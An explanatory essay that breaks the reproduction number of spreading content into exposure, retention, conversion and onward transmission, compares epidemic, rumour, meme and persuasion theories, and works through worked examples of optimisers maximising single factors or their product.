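# Content spread as a product of exposure, retention, conversion and onward transmission

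## The four factors and the reproduction number

Rumours, jokes, petitions, advertisements and news stories reach people either directly from a source, such as a broadcaster, or through people who already have them and pass them on. Research on the second route takes its central quantity, the reproduction number (R), from the study of infectious disease. R is the average number of new converts that one convert produces, where a convert is anyone who has accepted the content by believing it, joining something or buying something. When R is above 1, each round of converts is on average larger than the last, so content can spread widely from a small start. The rounds shrink and the spread dies out when R is below 1.

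Delamater, Street and colleagues (2019) recount in *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* that demographers first used the reproduction number to count offspring, and that George MacDonald brought it into epidemiology in the 1950s. They warn against treating it as a measure of speed. R is the number of new cases each case produces, so with an R of 1.2, a new round of cases could come every hour or every month.

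A single number doesn't explain why one petition takes off and another stalls. For that, R has to come apart into steps.

### From one share to the next

Exposure (e) is the number of new people who notice the content each time someone shares it. Suppose someone signs an online petition and posts the link for her friends. Most of them scroll past, but ten notice it for the first time, so e = 10. A friend who had already seen the petition wouldn't count.

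Of the ten, five still have the petition in mind when they get a chance to do something about it. Retention (k) is the share of those who notice the content who keep it in attention or memory long enough to accept it or pass it on. Here k = 0.5. (Businesses use "retention" for customers who return to a product, which is a different thing.)

Conversion (c) is the share of people keeping the content who also accept it, in this case by signing. With c = 0.3, the five people yield 1.5 signatures on average. Onward transmission (t) is the average number of times a converted person shares the content. Some signers post the link several times and many never do. If t = 0.8, 1.5 signers make 1.2 new posts.

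So one post has led to 1.2 posts. Counting from signer to signer gives the same figure: one signer makes 0.8 posts, eight people notice them, four keep the petition in mind and 1.2 sign. The steps form a loop, and it makes no difference where the counting starts:

R = e × k × c × t = 10 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.2

The denominators are easy to get wrong. Conversion is the share of people who accept the content among those who kept it, not among everyone who noticed it. In the example, 15% of those who notice the petition end up signing. Using that 15% as c with k = 0.5 counts the forgetting twice and gives R = 0.6, which wrongly implies that the petition is fading when it is growing. The formula leaves out people who share content without accepting it.

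Most models of spread use only two terms. Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2016), in *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, multiply the number of people each convert tells by the chance that a telling succeeds. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, a paper on new diseases, likewise multiplies contacts by transmissibility.

Brooks and Porter (2024), in *An "opinion reproduction number" for infodemics in a bounded-confidence content-spreading process*, simulate posts spreading on a network. In their simplest case, R is a probability times a count: the share of people receptive to a post times the average number of neighbours. The four-factor formula splits each of these in two. The count becomes e × t, the number of people who notice the content because of one convert (eight in the example), and the probability becomes k × c, the chance that one of those people converts (0.15).

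Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist, described the spread of memes as a product of four stages. In a Science News interview, *All kinds of outbreaks, from COVID-19 to violence, share the same principles*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski names four things that drive any contagion: how long people stay infectious, what opportunities they have to pass it on, the chance that it gets across, and how susceptible the other person is. These don't match e, k, c and t one to one. For example, duration and opportunity both affect t, since a person who stays enthusiastic for a month has more occasions to share.

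How many factors to split the chain into depends partly on what can be measured. *A Viral Branching Model for Predicting the Spread of Electronic Word-of-Mouth* (van der Lans, van Bruggen and colleagues, 2009) describes an email campaign in five stages: a person receives an invitation, reads it, clicks through to the website, takes part, and invites friends. An invited person's chance of taking part is the product of the probabilities of the three middle stages, and R is that chance times the number of new friends invited. The marketing agency had stored no data on reading or clicking, so the researchers could estimate only the product of the three probabilities. The same problem arises with k and c. A petition with k = 0.5 and c = 0.3 collects as many signatures as one with k = 0.3 and c = 0.5, and R alone doesn't show whether people forgot the petition or rejected it.

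### What follows from multiplying

A 10% gain in any one factor raises R by 10%. In the example, R rises from 1.2 to 1.32 whether each post reaches eleven people instead of ten or the petition persuades 33% instead of 30%.

This holds only for proportional gains. Adding 0.1 to conversion raises R to 1.6, while adding 0.1 to exposure raises it to only 1.212, because 0.1 is a third of 0.3 but a hundredth of 10. The best factor to work on therefore depends on how much money or effort a given percentage gain in each would take, which the formula does not include.

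If any factor is zero, the content does not spread, however large the others are. For example, a petition that everybody notices, remembers and signs, but that no signer shares, has R = 0. It gets signatures only from the people its organisers reached directly.

The factors also differ in how far they can rise. Retention and conversion are shares of people, so neither can exceed 1. In the example, perfect retention would double R to 2.4, and adding perfect conversion would raise it to 8, which is e × t. Making the petition more memorable or convincing cannot raise R any further, so R can exceed 1 only if e × t does. If each post reaches two new people and each signer posts 0.4 times, e × t is 0.8, and the petition will fade even if every reader remembers and signs it. If e × t is above 1, R can still be below 1 when k × c is small enough.

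### The threshold at R = 1

Calculating the size of an outbreak from R requires a model of many rounds. The usual model is the branching process, in which each carrier independently produces a random number of new carriers with mean R. It was first used in the late 19th century to calculate the probability that a family dies out. When applied to content, the process starts with seeds, people who get the content directly from its source rather than from another person. All the shares that descend from one seed make up a cascade.

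The model works only if R stays roughly the same from round to round. In *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020) checked this on two collections of retweets. The average number of new retweets per retweet was close to constant across the rounds with enough data to judge. Original posts averaged more retweets than later shares did, partly because the data left out every post that nobody had retweeted.

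Suppose N seeds convert and R is below 1. They produce N × R converts in the first round, N × R² in the second, and so on. Call the total T. Every convert in T is either a seed or the product of another convert, so T = N + R × T, which gives

T = N / (1 − R)

*Viral Marketing for the Real World* (Watts and Peretti, 2007) gives the example of 10,000 seeds and R = 0.5. The seeds bring in 5,000 people, those bring in 2,500, and the total approaches 20,000, twice the number of seeds. At R = 0.8, the total is five times the number of seeds. As a small check on the formula, Brooks and Porter's simulations with five sources and settings that put R at 0.5 ended with about ten shares on average.

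The total rises steeply as R approaches 1, so a 10% gain in one factor adds much more to it when R is already close to 1 than when R is low.

| R | Total converts per seed | R after a 10% gain | Total converts per seed after the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 2.22 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.88 | 8.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.99 | 100 |

For a disease, an R below 1 usually means a minor outbreak, because most outbreaks begin with one patient. An advertiser, however, can buy a hundred thousand seeds. Watts and Peretti base their marketing advice on this difference, arguing that a company with a large budget can benefit from content that never goes viral in the strict sense. Spending more increases the number of seeds, N, but does not change R.

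Above the threshold, the formula no longer applies because each round is larger than the last. A hundred seeds at R = 1.2 lead to 120 converts in the first round and about 619 in the tenth. These are averages, and a particular petition with R = 1.2 can easily fail. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* puts the probability that an outbreak dies out by chance at 1/Rⁿ, where n is the number of first cases. For R = 1.2, that is 83% with one seed and 16% with ten.

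Two petitions with the same R can have different chances of failure, depending on how unevenly people share. The 1/Rⁿ rule fits a population in which many carriers pass on nothing and a few pass on a lot. If the number of new converts per convert follows a Poisson distribution, which is less uneven, the chance of failure from one seed at R = 1.2 drops to about 69%. At R = 1 or below, the spread always dies out eventually.

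Growth above the threshold can't continue forever, because e falls as fewer people are left who haven't seen the content. At first, ten new people notice each post about the petition. Once one in six of the people a post would reach have already seen the petition, e has fallen to 8.3 and R to 1, and the rounds shrink from then on.

If posts reach people at random, epidemic theory gives the share of people who ever notice the content, P, as the solution to P = 1 − exp(−R × P), where R is the initial reproduction number. With R = 1.2, P is about 31%. Since only 15% of those who notice the petition sign it, fewer than 5% of the population sign. With R = 2, about 80% notice, but at the same signing rate only about 12% of the population sign, so most people can remain unconverted even when R is well above the threshold of 1.

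In the email campaign that van der Lans and colleagues studied, participants sent an average of 4.15 invitations and 26% of the friends who received one took part, so R started at 1.08. R fell to 0.87 by the end as more invitations went to people who had already received one or had already joined.

### Optimisers and their scores

So far the content has stayed fixed while people passed it along, but in practice a person or a process usually selects it. An optimiser is any process that changes or selects content to raise a measured score. Examples include an advertiser who tries ten versions of an advertisement and keeps the one that sells best, a ranking system that orders posts by predicted clicks, and a language model in training, if the training rewards text that persuades.

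A single-factor objective scores content on just one of the four factors, using a measure such as a click count or a test of persuasion. A product objective scores it on all four multiplied together, which is R. An optimiser with a single-factor objective is not penalised for lowering the other three factors, even though R falls to zero if any of them does. The two objectives can therefore favour different content.

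## Theories that multiply the stages of spread

Epidemiologists, a cyberneticist and a social psychologist have each divided all or part of an idea's path into stages. Most of them multiply the stages together, as the four-factor formula does. But they divide the path at different points, and they disagree on whether someone has to accept an idea before passing it on.

### Ideas as epidemics

The simplest epidemic model divides a population into susceptible people, who can catch the disease, infectious people, who can pass it on, and removed people, who have recovered or died. Goffman and Newill (1964), in *Generalization of Epidemic Theory*, applied epidemic theory to the transmission of ideas. In *Communication and Epidemic Processes*, Goffman and Newill (1967) argued that the theory covers any process in which information travels through a population, human or not. Daley and Gani (1999),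 in *Rumours*, trace the first rumour models in the probability literature to Rapoport and his co-workers, from 1948 onwards.

Applying an epidemic model to an idea means deciding what counts as catching it and what counts as recovering. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, in *The power of a good idea*, did this for Feynman diagrams, the drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. They counted physicists as adopters from their first paper that used or discussed the diagrams, and tracked the number of adopters from 1949 to 1954 in the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 in the Soviet Union. They had to go through the journals page by page because some authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and by the early 1950s many used the diagrams without citing the papers.

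Some of Bettencourt and colleagues' models had extra groups. One held people who had met the idea but weren't using it yet, which is roughly what retention measures. Another held sceptics, who had met the idea and rejected it, so they count as failures of conversion. Recovery was harder to adapt from disease models, because no immune system clears an idea and a physicist who left the field could return later and use the diagrams again. People also seek out useful ideas, whereas they avoid sick people. The fitted models gave the diagrams a long lifetime and showed signs of deliberate social organisation. Bettencourt and colleagues expect both to be typical of ideas but not of common epidemics.

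### How a rumour stops

A rumour, unlike a disease, can end because people stop telling it once it is no longer news. Daley and Kendall (1964), in *Epidemics and Rumours*, credited Goffman and Newill with the analogy between infection and information. They also warned that a rumour model may behave differently from an epidemic, even in broad outline, depending on how one assumes the spreading stops.

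In their model everyone is an ignorant, who hasn't heard the rumour, a spreader, who is telling it, or a stifler, who knows it and has stopped telling it. At the start there is one spreader and everyone else is ignorant. People then meet in pairs at random. Lebensztayn, Machado and Rodríguez (2010), in *Limit theorems for a general stochastic rumour model*, give the possible changes and their rates, where X, Y and Z are the current numbers of ignorants, spreaders and stiflers:

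| Meeting | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spreader and ignorant | X × Y | The ignorant becomes a spreader |
| Two spreaders | Y × (Y − 1) / 2 | Both become stiflers |
| Spreader and stifler | Y × Z | The spreader becomes a stifler |

Each rate is the number of possible pairs of that kind. A spreader in the rumour model stops only after meeting someone who already knows the rumour, so very few spreaders stop while very few people know it. In the standard disease model, infectious people recover after a while whether or not they meet anyone.

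The effect on R is easiest to calculate in a variant by Maki and Thompson, where one person starts each conversation and only that person can become a stifler. If a share x of the population has not yet heard the rumour, each conversation that a spreader starts produces a new spreader with probability x and turns the old one into a stifler with probability 1 − x. As long as x hardly changes, a spreader tells an average of x / (1 − x) new people before stopping. That is 99 people when 99% have not heard it, and one person when half have not. R is therefore very large at the start of every rumour and falls below 1 once more than half the population has heard it. A rumour has no threshold to clear at the outset. This is one example of Daley and Gani's point that a different mechanism of removal leads to different conclusions from those for epidemics.

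In a large population, about 20.3% of people never hear the rumour in either the original model or the variant. Everyone who hears the rumour becomes a spreader, so each of them accounts for two conversations, the one in which they heard it and the wasted one that made them stop. If a share P of the population hears the rumour, there are 2P conversations per member of the population, with targets chosen at random. The chance that all of them miss a given person is exp(−2P), so P = 1 − exp(−2P). This is the equation for the final size of an epidemic with R = 2.

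Lebensztayn and colleagues add people who hear the rumour but have no interest in repeating it. If a hearer becomes a spreader with probability q, and a spreader who meets someone who already knows the rumour stops with probability α, their result amounts to replacing the 2 in the equation with 1 + q/α. This value is above 1 whenever hearers have any chance of repeating the rumour. With q = 0.1 and α = 1, only one hearer in ten repeats the rumour, yet it still reaches about 18% of the population. With q = 1 and α = 0.5, every hearer repeats it, spreaders stop in only half of their meetings with people who already know it, and about 94% of the population hears it.

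The exact rule for when spreaders stop has a large effect on how many people hear the rumour. Lebensztayn and colleagues mention an essay in which Hayes admits he simulated the wrong model. He let one person start each conversation, as in the variant, but made both people stop when two spreaders met. This doubled the number who stopped in such meetings and raised the share of people who never heard the rumour from 20.3% to 28.5%.

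In terms of the four factors, meetings with ignorants are exposure, and retention is 1 because nobody forgets. The probability q takes the place of conversion, although it measures interest rather than belief. Onward transmission depends on the stopping rule, so both e and t fall as the rumour spreads, whereas in the petition example only e fell as more people saw the petition. It is doubtful how far the stopping rule applies online, since people who post to hundreds of followers seldom find out which of them had already seen the story.

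### Memes and their fitness

Heylighen's 1998 conference paper *What makes a meme successful* comes closest to the four-factor formula. He defines a meme as a pattern of information that is held in one person's memory and can be copied into another's. To be copied, a meme has to pass through four stages.

The first stage is assimilation, in which a person notices the meme, understands it and accepts it. You can understand the claim that little green men from Mars built your car, but you will probably reject it. The second stage is retention in memory. Most people who hear the result of an election in Swaziland forget it within a week. The third stage, expression, turns the memory into something others can perceive, such as speech, a text or a way of walking, and it doesn't require a conscious decision. Finally, transmission carries the expression to other people. A manuscript can end up in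 a shredder, or a publisher can print thousands of copies. Heylighen thinks that since the arrival of mass media, successful and unsuccessful memes differ most at this stage.

The fitness of a meme is the product of the four:

F = A × R × E × T

A is the share of encountered copies that a person assimilates. R here is retention, the share of assimilated memes that stay in memory, not the reproduction number. E is the number of times a person expresses a retained meme, and T is the number of copies of each expression that reach a potential new host. A and R can't exceed 1, while E and T have no upper limit, though Heylighen expects E to be more restricted than T. F is zero if any of the four factors is zero.

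He also notes that a meme can spread (F > 1) only if E or T is above 1. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the product E × T must also be above 1, as e × t must be in the four-factor formula.

Heylighen also describes F as the number of memes at one time step divided by the number at the previous step. This ratio equals the product only if the old hosts have dropped out by the next step. Suppose 100 people hold a meme, never forget it and pass it to 50 others. The ratio is then 1.5, while the product is 0.5. The reproduction number avoids the ambiguity because it counts only new converts.

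In 2001 he revised T in *Meme fitness*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica Web, defining it as the number of potential new hosts that an expression reaches. The page suggests that a better estimate is the number of copies times how long each copy lasts times the number of people who come across a copy per unit of time. A poster hung for ten days on a street where 200 new people pass it each day would have T = 2,000, whereas the 1998 wording might count it as one copy.

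The petition from the first section shows how the two formulas correspond. Say each post appears on the screens of 40 people, so T = 40, and each signer posts 0.8 times, so E = 0.8. Ten of the 40 notice the petition and two of those agree with it when they read it, so A = 2/40 = 0.05. On average, 1.5 of those two remember it long enough to sign, so retention is 0.75. The product is 1.2, the same as before.

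The 0.05 combines noticing with accepting, so the formula can't distinguish between petitions with opposite weaknesses. A petition has the same A whether 20 people notice it and a tenth of them accept it, or only four notice it and half of them accept it. The four-factor formula separates the two steps, putting noticing into e and accepting into c.

Heylighen's more original contribution is a list of traits that should help a meme through each stage. He sorts them by whether the selection comes from the outside world (objective), the individual (subjective), interactions between people (intersubjective) or the meme's own structure (meme-centred).

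| What selects | Helps assimilation | Helps retention | Helps expression | Helps transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside world (objective) | Distinctiveness | Controllability, invariance | | |
| Individual person (subjective) | Simplicity, novelty, coherence | Utility, coherence | | |
| Dealings between people (intersubjective) | Formality, authority | Conformity | Expressivity | Publicity |
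| The meme itself (meme-centred) | Self-justification | Intolerance, self-reinforcement | Proselytism | Proselytism |

Invariance means that a thing keeps recurring however one looks at it, and controllability means that it responds to what one does. Coherence means that a meme fits what a person already believes, while self-justification means that its parts support each other. A self-reinforcing meme leads people to rehearse it, for instance through prayer. An intolerant meme excludes rival memes, and a proselytising one encourages people to spread it. A meme can score well on these last traits without benefiting its hosts.

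A trait can also both help and hinder an idea's spread. Formality, meaning precise and unambiguous wording, helps people take in the idea the speaker had in mind. Informal wording is often simpler and so easier to take in, but people may then take in a different idea. The formula does not account for this change, because it measures how many copies are made but not whether they match the original. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Memetic Selection Criteria*, a companion page, acknowledges that the criteria sometimes contradict one another.

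Heylighen has no method for working out the four numbers from a meme's scores on the criteria, and he calls the theory too undeveloped to fix the parameters of the equation unambiguously. It does predict that, other things being equal, a meme that scores better on one criterion will become more common than one that scores worse. Researchers can test this prediction, and some have since applied the criteria to hoaxes. But other things are often not equal. If simpler wording raises assimilation but makes the meme less useful to remember, researchers can't tell which version will become more common until they measure both effects.

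### Reception and yielding

In the late 1960s, the American social psychologist William McGuire worked out what happens when a trait has opposite effects on two stages. He divided persuasion into two stages, which Chaiken (1980) describes as reception (attention and comprehension) and yielding to what one has received. In this account, a speaker, a message or an audience affects persuasion only through reception or yielding. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is then the chance that the person takes it in, times the chance that they yield after taking it in. If these are 0.8 and 0.5, the message works 40% of the time.

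Suppose that people who know more about politics follow political arguments better but are harder to persuade because they can think of objections. If knowledge is measured on a scale s from 0 to 1, and the chance of reception is s and the chance of yielding is 1 − s, then the chance of persuasion is s × (1 − s). This is 0.09 for someone at 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 at 0.9. The argument works best on people in the middle, because the least informed usually miss it and the best informed usually reject it.

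This follows because only proportional changes matter in a product. Going from 0.1 to 0.2 on the scale doubles reception and lowers yielding by only 11%, while going from 0.8 to 0.9 raises reception by 12.5% and halves yielding. The best level is where a small increase raises reception by the same percentage as it lowers yielding.

That level needn't be exactly in the middle. If a slogan is so easy that even people at the bottom of the scale understand it half the time, reception might be 0.5 + 0.5 × s. The product is then highest at s = 0, so the slogan works best on the people who know least. If an argument is so hard that reception is only s², it works best on people two-thirds of the way up the scale. All these curves are invented. The general result holds only when the percentage gains shrink, or the percentage losses grow, as the trait increases.

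The same reasoning applies to traits of the message. Adding detail to an advertisement may give readers better reasons to buy, but it may also make some of them stop before the end. If most of the persuasive effect comes from the first few reasons and most people abandon a long text, the best length is intermediate.

McGuire's two links fit inside Heylighen's assimilation stage, where they separate taking in a meme from accepting it. Attention belongs to exposure, and yielding is conversion. Comprehension doesn't match any of the four factors exactly, but it is closest to retention, since people rarely retain an argument they couldn't follow. The chain leaves out onward transmission because it ends with a single person's opinion.

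The chain also assumes that people yield to the arguments they have received. Chaiken studied how simple rules, or cognitive heuristics, affect persuasion. Someone who relies on the rule that experts are usually right may agree with a professor despite understanding very little of the lecture. Some attention is still necessary, but low comprehension no longer guarantees low conversion.

### Duration, opportunities, transmission and susceptibility

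Adam Kucharski's four factors describe how disease spreads and centre on the number of contacts. In The TED Interview, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he calls them duration (the days a person is infectious), opportunities (contacts per day), transmission probability (the chance that one contact passes on the virus) and susceptibility (the share of the population who would become infected and infectious if the virus reached them).

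Multiplying the four gives R. He put duration at about a week, conversations at about 10 to 15 a day and susceptibility at close to 100%. R was two to three at the time, so the virus would have spread in only about 2% to 4% of conversations. But at close gatherings such as group meals, his team found that about a third of contacts caught it. The transmission probability therefore depends on the kind of contact as well as on the virus, and calculating it from R and the other three factors gives an average over very different situations.

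The same infection can have different values of R. In *Connecting the DOTS*, Kucharski recalls that researchers estimated the R of SARS at around 0.8 for the small clusters in Guangdong between November 2002 and January 2003. A couple of months later, in Hong Kong, it was above 2. Breaking R into its components shows investigators what might have changed.

Kucharski uses the factors to compare ways of countering the spread of ideas. Removing harmful posts reduces the opportunities for contagion, but online outbreaks move so fast that platforms struggle to keep up. In the interview with Science News, he suggests that reducing susceptibility may work better, and gives the example of platforms that showed reliable information first to anyone who searched for COVID. *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion* (Kucharski, 2016) models online games in which players nominate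 their friends.

Duration times opportunities is the number of contacts one carrier has, which corresponds to e × t. Transmission probability times susceptibility corresponds to k × c. The match is slightly off because susceptibility also excludes people who have already had the infection, whereas the four-factor formula excludes from e people who have already seen the content. Kucharski's duration is a property of the person, unlike the similar term in Heylighen's later version of T, which is a property of the copy, such as a book on a library shelf.

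Contacts between people don't account for all exposure, as Kucharski found from his own lectures. In 2016 he gave two talks on similar topics within a week, one at the Royal Institution in London and one at Google, and both went up on YouTube channels with similar numbers of subscribers. Over the next year or so, the Royal Institution talk drew more than a million views and the Google talk about 10,000. Kucharski reports in *Going viral* that YouTube had put the Royal Institution talk on its homepage, and that almost 90% of its viewers came from there or from the lists of suggested videos. Most of these viewers were seeds by the definitions in the first section, so the homepage raised N and not R. Viewers who came from the suggestions are harder to classify, because YouTube suggested the talk more as more people watched it. Earlier viewers therefore helped it reach others without sharing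 it, an effect that a count of contacts between people leaves out.

### Passing on without accepting

People normally can't pass on a virus unless it has infected them. Heylighen applies this to ideas by making acceptance part of his first stage, and says that someone who rejects a claim will in general not memorise it. But his own example, the story of the little green men and the car, suggests that people can remember and pass on claims they reject. The story is easy to remember and repeat, and he could publish it without believing it.

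The rumour model doesn't require belief. In its original form, everyone who hears the rumour starts telling it, and in the later version a hearer needs only some interest in repeating it. The physicists who cited the papers on Feynman diagrams without using the diagrams also passed on an idea they hadn't adopted, or at least a reference to it.

The disagreement can affect whether a formula predicts any spread at all. In the petition example, ten people notice each post and five keep it in mind. If the petition is so foolish that nobody signs it, conversion is zero, so Heylighen's formula and the four-factor formula both give zero. But if each of the five shares it 0.3 times on average to make fun of it, every post leads to 1.5 new posts, and the petition spreads widely without collecting any signatures. A formula that counts only converts leaves out this spread, though whether the spread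 counts as success depends on what the petition's author wanted.

The table sets each theory against the four factors.

| | Rumour model | Meme fitness | Reception and yielding | Contagion factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure (e) | Meetings with ignorants | Transmission, plus the noticing part of assimilation | Attention | Opportunities, less the people who already have it |
| Retention (k) | Always 1, since nobody forgets | Retention, but counted after acceptance | Comprehension is the nearest match | Part of transmission probability |
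| Conversion (c) | Interest in repeating the rumour | The accepting part of assimilation | Yielding | Susceptibility and part of transmission probability |
| Onward transmission (t) | Tellings before the spreader stops | Expression | Absent | Duration and opportunities |
| Is acceptance necessary for passing it on? | No | Yes | Not covered | Yes, in the form of infection |

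## What maximising one factor, or the product, does in theory

More provocative wording may bring a petition more attention and fewer signatures. How far an optimiser takes such a change depends on its score.

Let x measure how provocative the wording is, from 0 for the petition as it stands to 1 for the most provocative version its organisers could write. Suppose that along this scale the number of people who notice each post rises steadily from 10 to 18, while the share of keepers (people who keep the petition in mind) who sign it falls steadily from 0.3 to 0.15:

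e = 10 + 8x

c = 0.3 − 0.15x

Retention and onward transmission stay at 0.5 and 0.8.

An optimiser that maximises exposure alone raises x all the way to 1, because e keeps rising until then. At that point R = 18 × 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.8 = 1.08. Exposure is up by 80%, but R is down from 1.2, so a hundred signers lead to about 216 in the tenth round instead of 619. An optimiser that maximises conversion alone leaves x at 0.

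An optimiser that maximises the product has to trade gains in some factors against losses in others, as in McGuire's theory of reception and yielding. It raises x as long as the total percentage gain exceeds the total percentage loss, and stops when the two are equal.

Logarithms give the same rule exactly, because they turn the product into a sum:

ln R = ln e + ln k + ln c + ln t

R is highest where ln R is highest. If that point lies inside the scale, the slope of ln R there is zero. The slope of ln e is e′/e, where e′ is the rate at which e changes with x, and the same goes for the other factors. So the stopping point satisfies

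e′/e + k′/k + c′/c + t′/t = 0

In the petition example, k and t are constant, so only e and c vary with x. At x = 0, raising x by 0.01 increases exposure by 0.8% and lowers conversion by 0.5%, so the product rises. Near x = 1, the same step increases exposure by only 0.44% and lowers conversion by 1%, so the product falls. The two effects cancel at x = 0.375, where the product is largest.

| Score | x | e | c | R |
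|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion only | 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Product | 0.375 | 13 | 0.244 | 1.27 |
| Exposure only | 1 | 18 | 0.15 | 1.08 |

The product isn't always highest at an intermediate x. If provocative wording lowered conversion only to 0.25, the percentage gains would outweigh the losses along the whole scale. The product optimiser would then choose the same petition as the exposure optimiser, at x = 1, with R = 1.8. Maximising one factor and maximising the product lead to different choices only when the feature that raises that factor lowers another enough.

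The best setting also depends on the audience. *Prevalence and Propagation of Fake News* (2021) models every article as having a degree of truthfulness and a degree of bias. Readers share truthful articles more, whatever the bias, but a strongly biased article can't be fully truthful. An untruthful article with a single reader spreads best when its bias matches the reader's belief as closely as the limit on truthfulness allows. No single bias matches an audience with widely differing beliefs, and the article's highest possible sharing rate falls as those beliefs diverge.

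### When people share what they don't accept

The formula for R counts only shares by converts, so it misses the petition that people pass around to make fun of it. To include them, count keepers instead of signers. Let t1 be the average number of shares by a keeper who signs and t0 the average number by a keeper who doesn't. Each keeper then produces an average of S new keepers, where

S = e × k × [c × t1 + (1 − c) × t0]

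The bracket is the average number of shares per keeper, over signers and non-signers. Growth now depends on whether S is above 1.

Say t1 is 0.8 for both versions of the petition. Few people share the original without signing it, so t0 = 0.1. The provocative version annoys people, and some of those who refuse to sign it share it to complain, so t0 = 0.4.

Original: S = 10 × 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 1.55

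Provocative: S = 18 × 0.5 × (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.4) = 4.14

The provocative version does worse than the other version on R but far better on S. Most of its shares come from people who rejected it, and its S would be 3.6 even if nobody signed.

The bracket equals t0 + c × (t1 − t0), so conversion affects spread only through the gap between t1 and t0. A 10% gain in conversion raises S by 6.8% for the original petition but by only 1.3% for the provocative one, so optimising for spread does little to protect the conversion rate there. If non-signers shared more than signers, a higher conversion rate would reduce spread.

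The number of signatures can still go up. Starting from 100 keepers, the two versions produce:

| Round | Original: new keepers | Original: signatures | Provocative: new keepers | Provocative: signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 155 | 47 | 414 | 62 |
| 2 | 240 | 72 | 1,714 | 257 |
| 3 | 372 | 112 | 7,096 | 1,064 |

An organiser who wants signatures might therefore accept a conversion rate half as high. The provocative version's advantage lasts only while there are new people to reach. If S replaces R in the epidemic final-size equation, about 61% of the population eventually notice the original and 98% the provocative version. Since 15% of those who notice the original sign it, compared with 7.5% for the provocative version, the original ends with signatures from about 9% of the population and the provocative version with about 7%.

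These figures assume that a post persuades the same share of readers whoever writes it. A post that ridicules the petition would probably persuade fewer, so the provocative version would collect fewer signatures than they imply but spread just as far.

Lower credibility can help a false story spread even when nobody knowingly shares falsehoods. Danenberg and Fudenberg (2024), in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)*, model a platform where users like to share stories that are true and interesting, but checking a story takes effort. A false story's credibility is the chance that a user who pays no attention will fail to recognise it as false. Users who pay attention always recognise it. The story therefore gets past a user with probability

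credibility × (1 − attention)

In this model, users pay more attention when false stories are more credible, and this can mean that a more credible false story gets past fewer users. For a given mix of stories, the best level of attention is proportional to credibility. If attention is 0.8 times credibility, a false story with credibility 0.9 gets past 25% of users, and one with credibility 0.6 gets past 31%.

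Danenberg and Fudenberg conclude that producers of false stories may choose implausible ones even when plausible ones are no more expensive to produce. They also conclude that a platform may do better with no fact-checking than with checks on a small share of stories, because partial checking makes users trust stories without a warning more. The model assumes that all false stories are equally credible, so the first result applies only to producers who are numerous or large enough to affect how carefully people read. A single producer who made one story more plausible would still gain from it, because one story wouldn't change how carefully people read.

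In the model, exposure can also rise for all content at once, so that each share puts more copies in front of other users. The proportion of true stories then rises if users are more likely to share a true story they see than a false one, and falls if they are less likely to.

### What each score should favour

The formula suggests what kind of content each objective would produce. The table lists predictions, and some of them may be wrong.

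| Score | Content it should favour | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure (e) | Startling headlines and pictures | The trust of people who read on |
| Retention (k) | Short, repetitive or rhyming wording | Reasons that take time to explain |
| Conversion (c) | Small requests, and claims that keepers already half believe | Interest to anyone outside a narrow group |
| Onward transmission (t) | Appeals to share, rewards for recruiting friends | People who would sign but don't want to recruit |
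| Product (R) | Content that is fairly striking, memorable and credible, with some reason to pass it on | The highest possible value of any one factor |

Many of these traits appear among Heylighen's selection criteria.

Conversion and onward transmission are averages over people who got through an earlier step, so an optimiser can raise them by losing less committed people earlier. If a petition is so dull that only one of the ten people who notice it remembers it, and that person is already a committed supporter, its conversion rate may be perfect. But R would be 10 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the petition would fade. Demanding a pledge from every signer might raise sharing to 3 posts per signer but cut conversion to 0.03, and R would be only 0.45.

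The prediction for exposure changes when people can leave. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for recommendations on a platform that ranks by engagement. Creators can raise engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks such as clickbait, which users dislike. Users skip items that would leave them worse off, so a creator who uses more tricks has to add quality to keep the audience. In equilibrium, better content usually contains more tricks, and the paper reports the same positive correlation in Twitter data.

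A score that rewards clickbait therefore doesn't have to fill a platform with worthless content. But in the model, under some conditions, users are worse off than they would be with random recommendations, and the platform gets less engagement than if it had ranked by quality, because creators adapt to the score. Making tricks harder for creators to use can also lower the average quality of what people consume, probably because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for them.

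### Adding instead of multiplying

Many scores are weighted sums of several measures, as ranking scores on social platforms often are. A weighted sum can reach its maximum when one of the factors is zero, which would make R zero too.

Suppose the petition's organisers divide their effort between attracting attention and making the case. If a is the share they spend on attention, let e = 20a and c = 0.6 × (1 − a). An even split gives e = 10 and c = 0.3, the original petition. To add the two factors, the organisers first divide each by its maximum, so that both run from 0 to 1, and then give exposure a weight of 0.6 and conversion 0.4:

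Score = 0.6 × a + 0.4 × (1 − a)

The even split scores 0.5. Putting all the effort into attention scores 0.6, the highest possible, but then 20 people notice the petition per post and nobody signs it. With equal weights, every split scores 0.5, so the sum doesn't distinguish between them. The product a × (1 − a) is highest at the even split.

Maximising a weighted sum doesn't always put all the effort into one factor. If both factors have diminishing returns, so that e depends on the square root of a and c on the square root of 1 − a, the sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 is highest when about 69% of the effort goes into attention. The product is still highest at 50%. Maximising the sum can now produce a workable petition, but the result depends on weights that someone has to choose.

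Adding the logarithms of the factors avoids the problem. With equal weights, maximising this sum is the same as maximising the product. The logarithm of a factor falls without limit as the factor approaches zero, so no gain elsewhere can make up for losing a factor entirely.

A sum is the right calculation for separate routes to the same result, while steps that have to happen one after another multiply. People have to notice a petition before they can keep it in mind, so e and k multiply. A share can come from a signer or from someone who refused to sign, so the formula for S adds the two, and S can stay high when conversion is zero.

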